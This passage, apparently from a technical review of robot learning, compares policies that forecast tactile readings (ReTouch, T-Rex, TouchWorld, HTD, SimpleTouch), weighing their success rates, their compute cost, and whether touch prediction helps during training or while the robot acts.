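| T-Rex | 17% | 6% | 15% | 3% | 65% |
| TouchGuide | 35.9% | 30.3% | – | – | 58.0% |

ViTacFormer succeeded in 38 of 40 trials on its developers' own robot, but averaged 33.1% in the ReTouch tests and 3% in the T-Rex tests. The tests used different tasks, hands and amounts of data, and the teams differed in how carefully they set up rival methods. T-Rex's 65% may therefore be a stronger or weaker result than ReTouch's 83.6%, and none of these figures can be compared with HTD's 63%.

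### Forecasts in training or at work

Only comparisons within a study can show whether a robot should use its touch forecasts. WT-UMI makes one on a humanoid by switching on and off a controller that uses the robot's force predictions. The policies learned to predict force in every case, but with the controller off, the robot made little or no use of the predictions, much as in touch dreaming. Switching the controller on kept the contact better centred, but its effect on success is unclear, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 9 percentage points. Turning a ball or a pillow doesn't demand much precision, so the controller might matter more for a tight insertion.

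SimpleTouch's simulated trials compared the two designs more cleanly. The version that discarded its forecasts did slightly better than the two that used them to act. Those two made one forecast per chunk, an approach that also brought ReTouch almost no benefit.

The ReTouch tests include another partial comparison, because their version of Tactile-VLA predicts touch only in training. Both policies started from the same pretrained VLA, π0, and learned from the same demonstrations. ReTouch scored 18.4 points higher, but much of that lead may come from its touch encoder, which keeps the regions of each finger separate, while Tactile-VLA compresses all the readings into a single token. With a plain encoder, ReTouch scored 69.1%, only 3.9 points above Tactile-VLA.

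The two policies differed more when something unexpected happened. In one test, an experimenter pulled a bottle out of the robot's grasp, and the robot could try to pick it up again. ReTouch scored 85% and Tactile-VLA scored 45%. A version of π0.5 that takes touch as an input but doesn't predict it scored 55%, so this test provides no evidence that predicting touch in training prepares a robot for surprises.

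Predicting touch only during training requires the least computation when the robot acts. ReTouch takes about 20 milliseconds for each revision and has to be trained for updates within a chunk. TouchWorld needs a 4-billion-parameter planner and a 5-billion-parameter world model, as well as its two action networks. T-Rex avoids the computation of forecasting touch, but it still needs a second network that can run several times per chunk.

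A robot doesn't need to forecast touch as it acts in order to react faster. SimpleTouch did better on insertions when it carried out only half of each chunk before taking new readings, and HTD could do the same if its network runs quickly enough. Another option is to train HTD with touch dreaming, so that the forecasts shape the policy, and then add a fast correction layer like TouchWorld's to handle slips.

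None of these studies tests that combination, or trains one network to predict touch and then compares discarding the forecast with revising it throughout each chunk. ReTouch comes close, but its version without forecasts was also trained without touch prediction. Testing a version that is trained to predict touch, doesn't use the forecast on the robot and still updates its actions within each chunk would show how much of ReTouch's gain depends on having a forecast while it acts.
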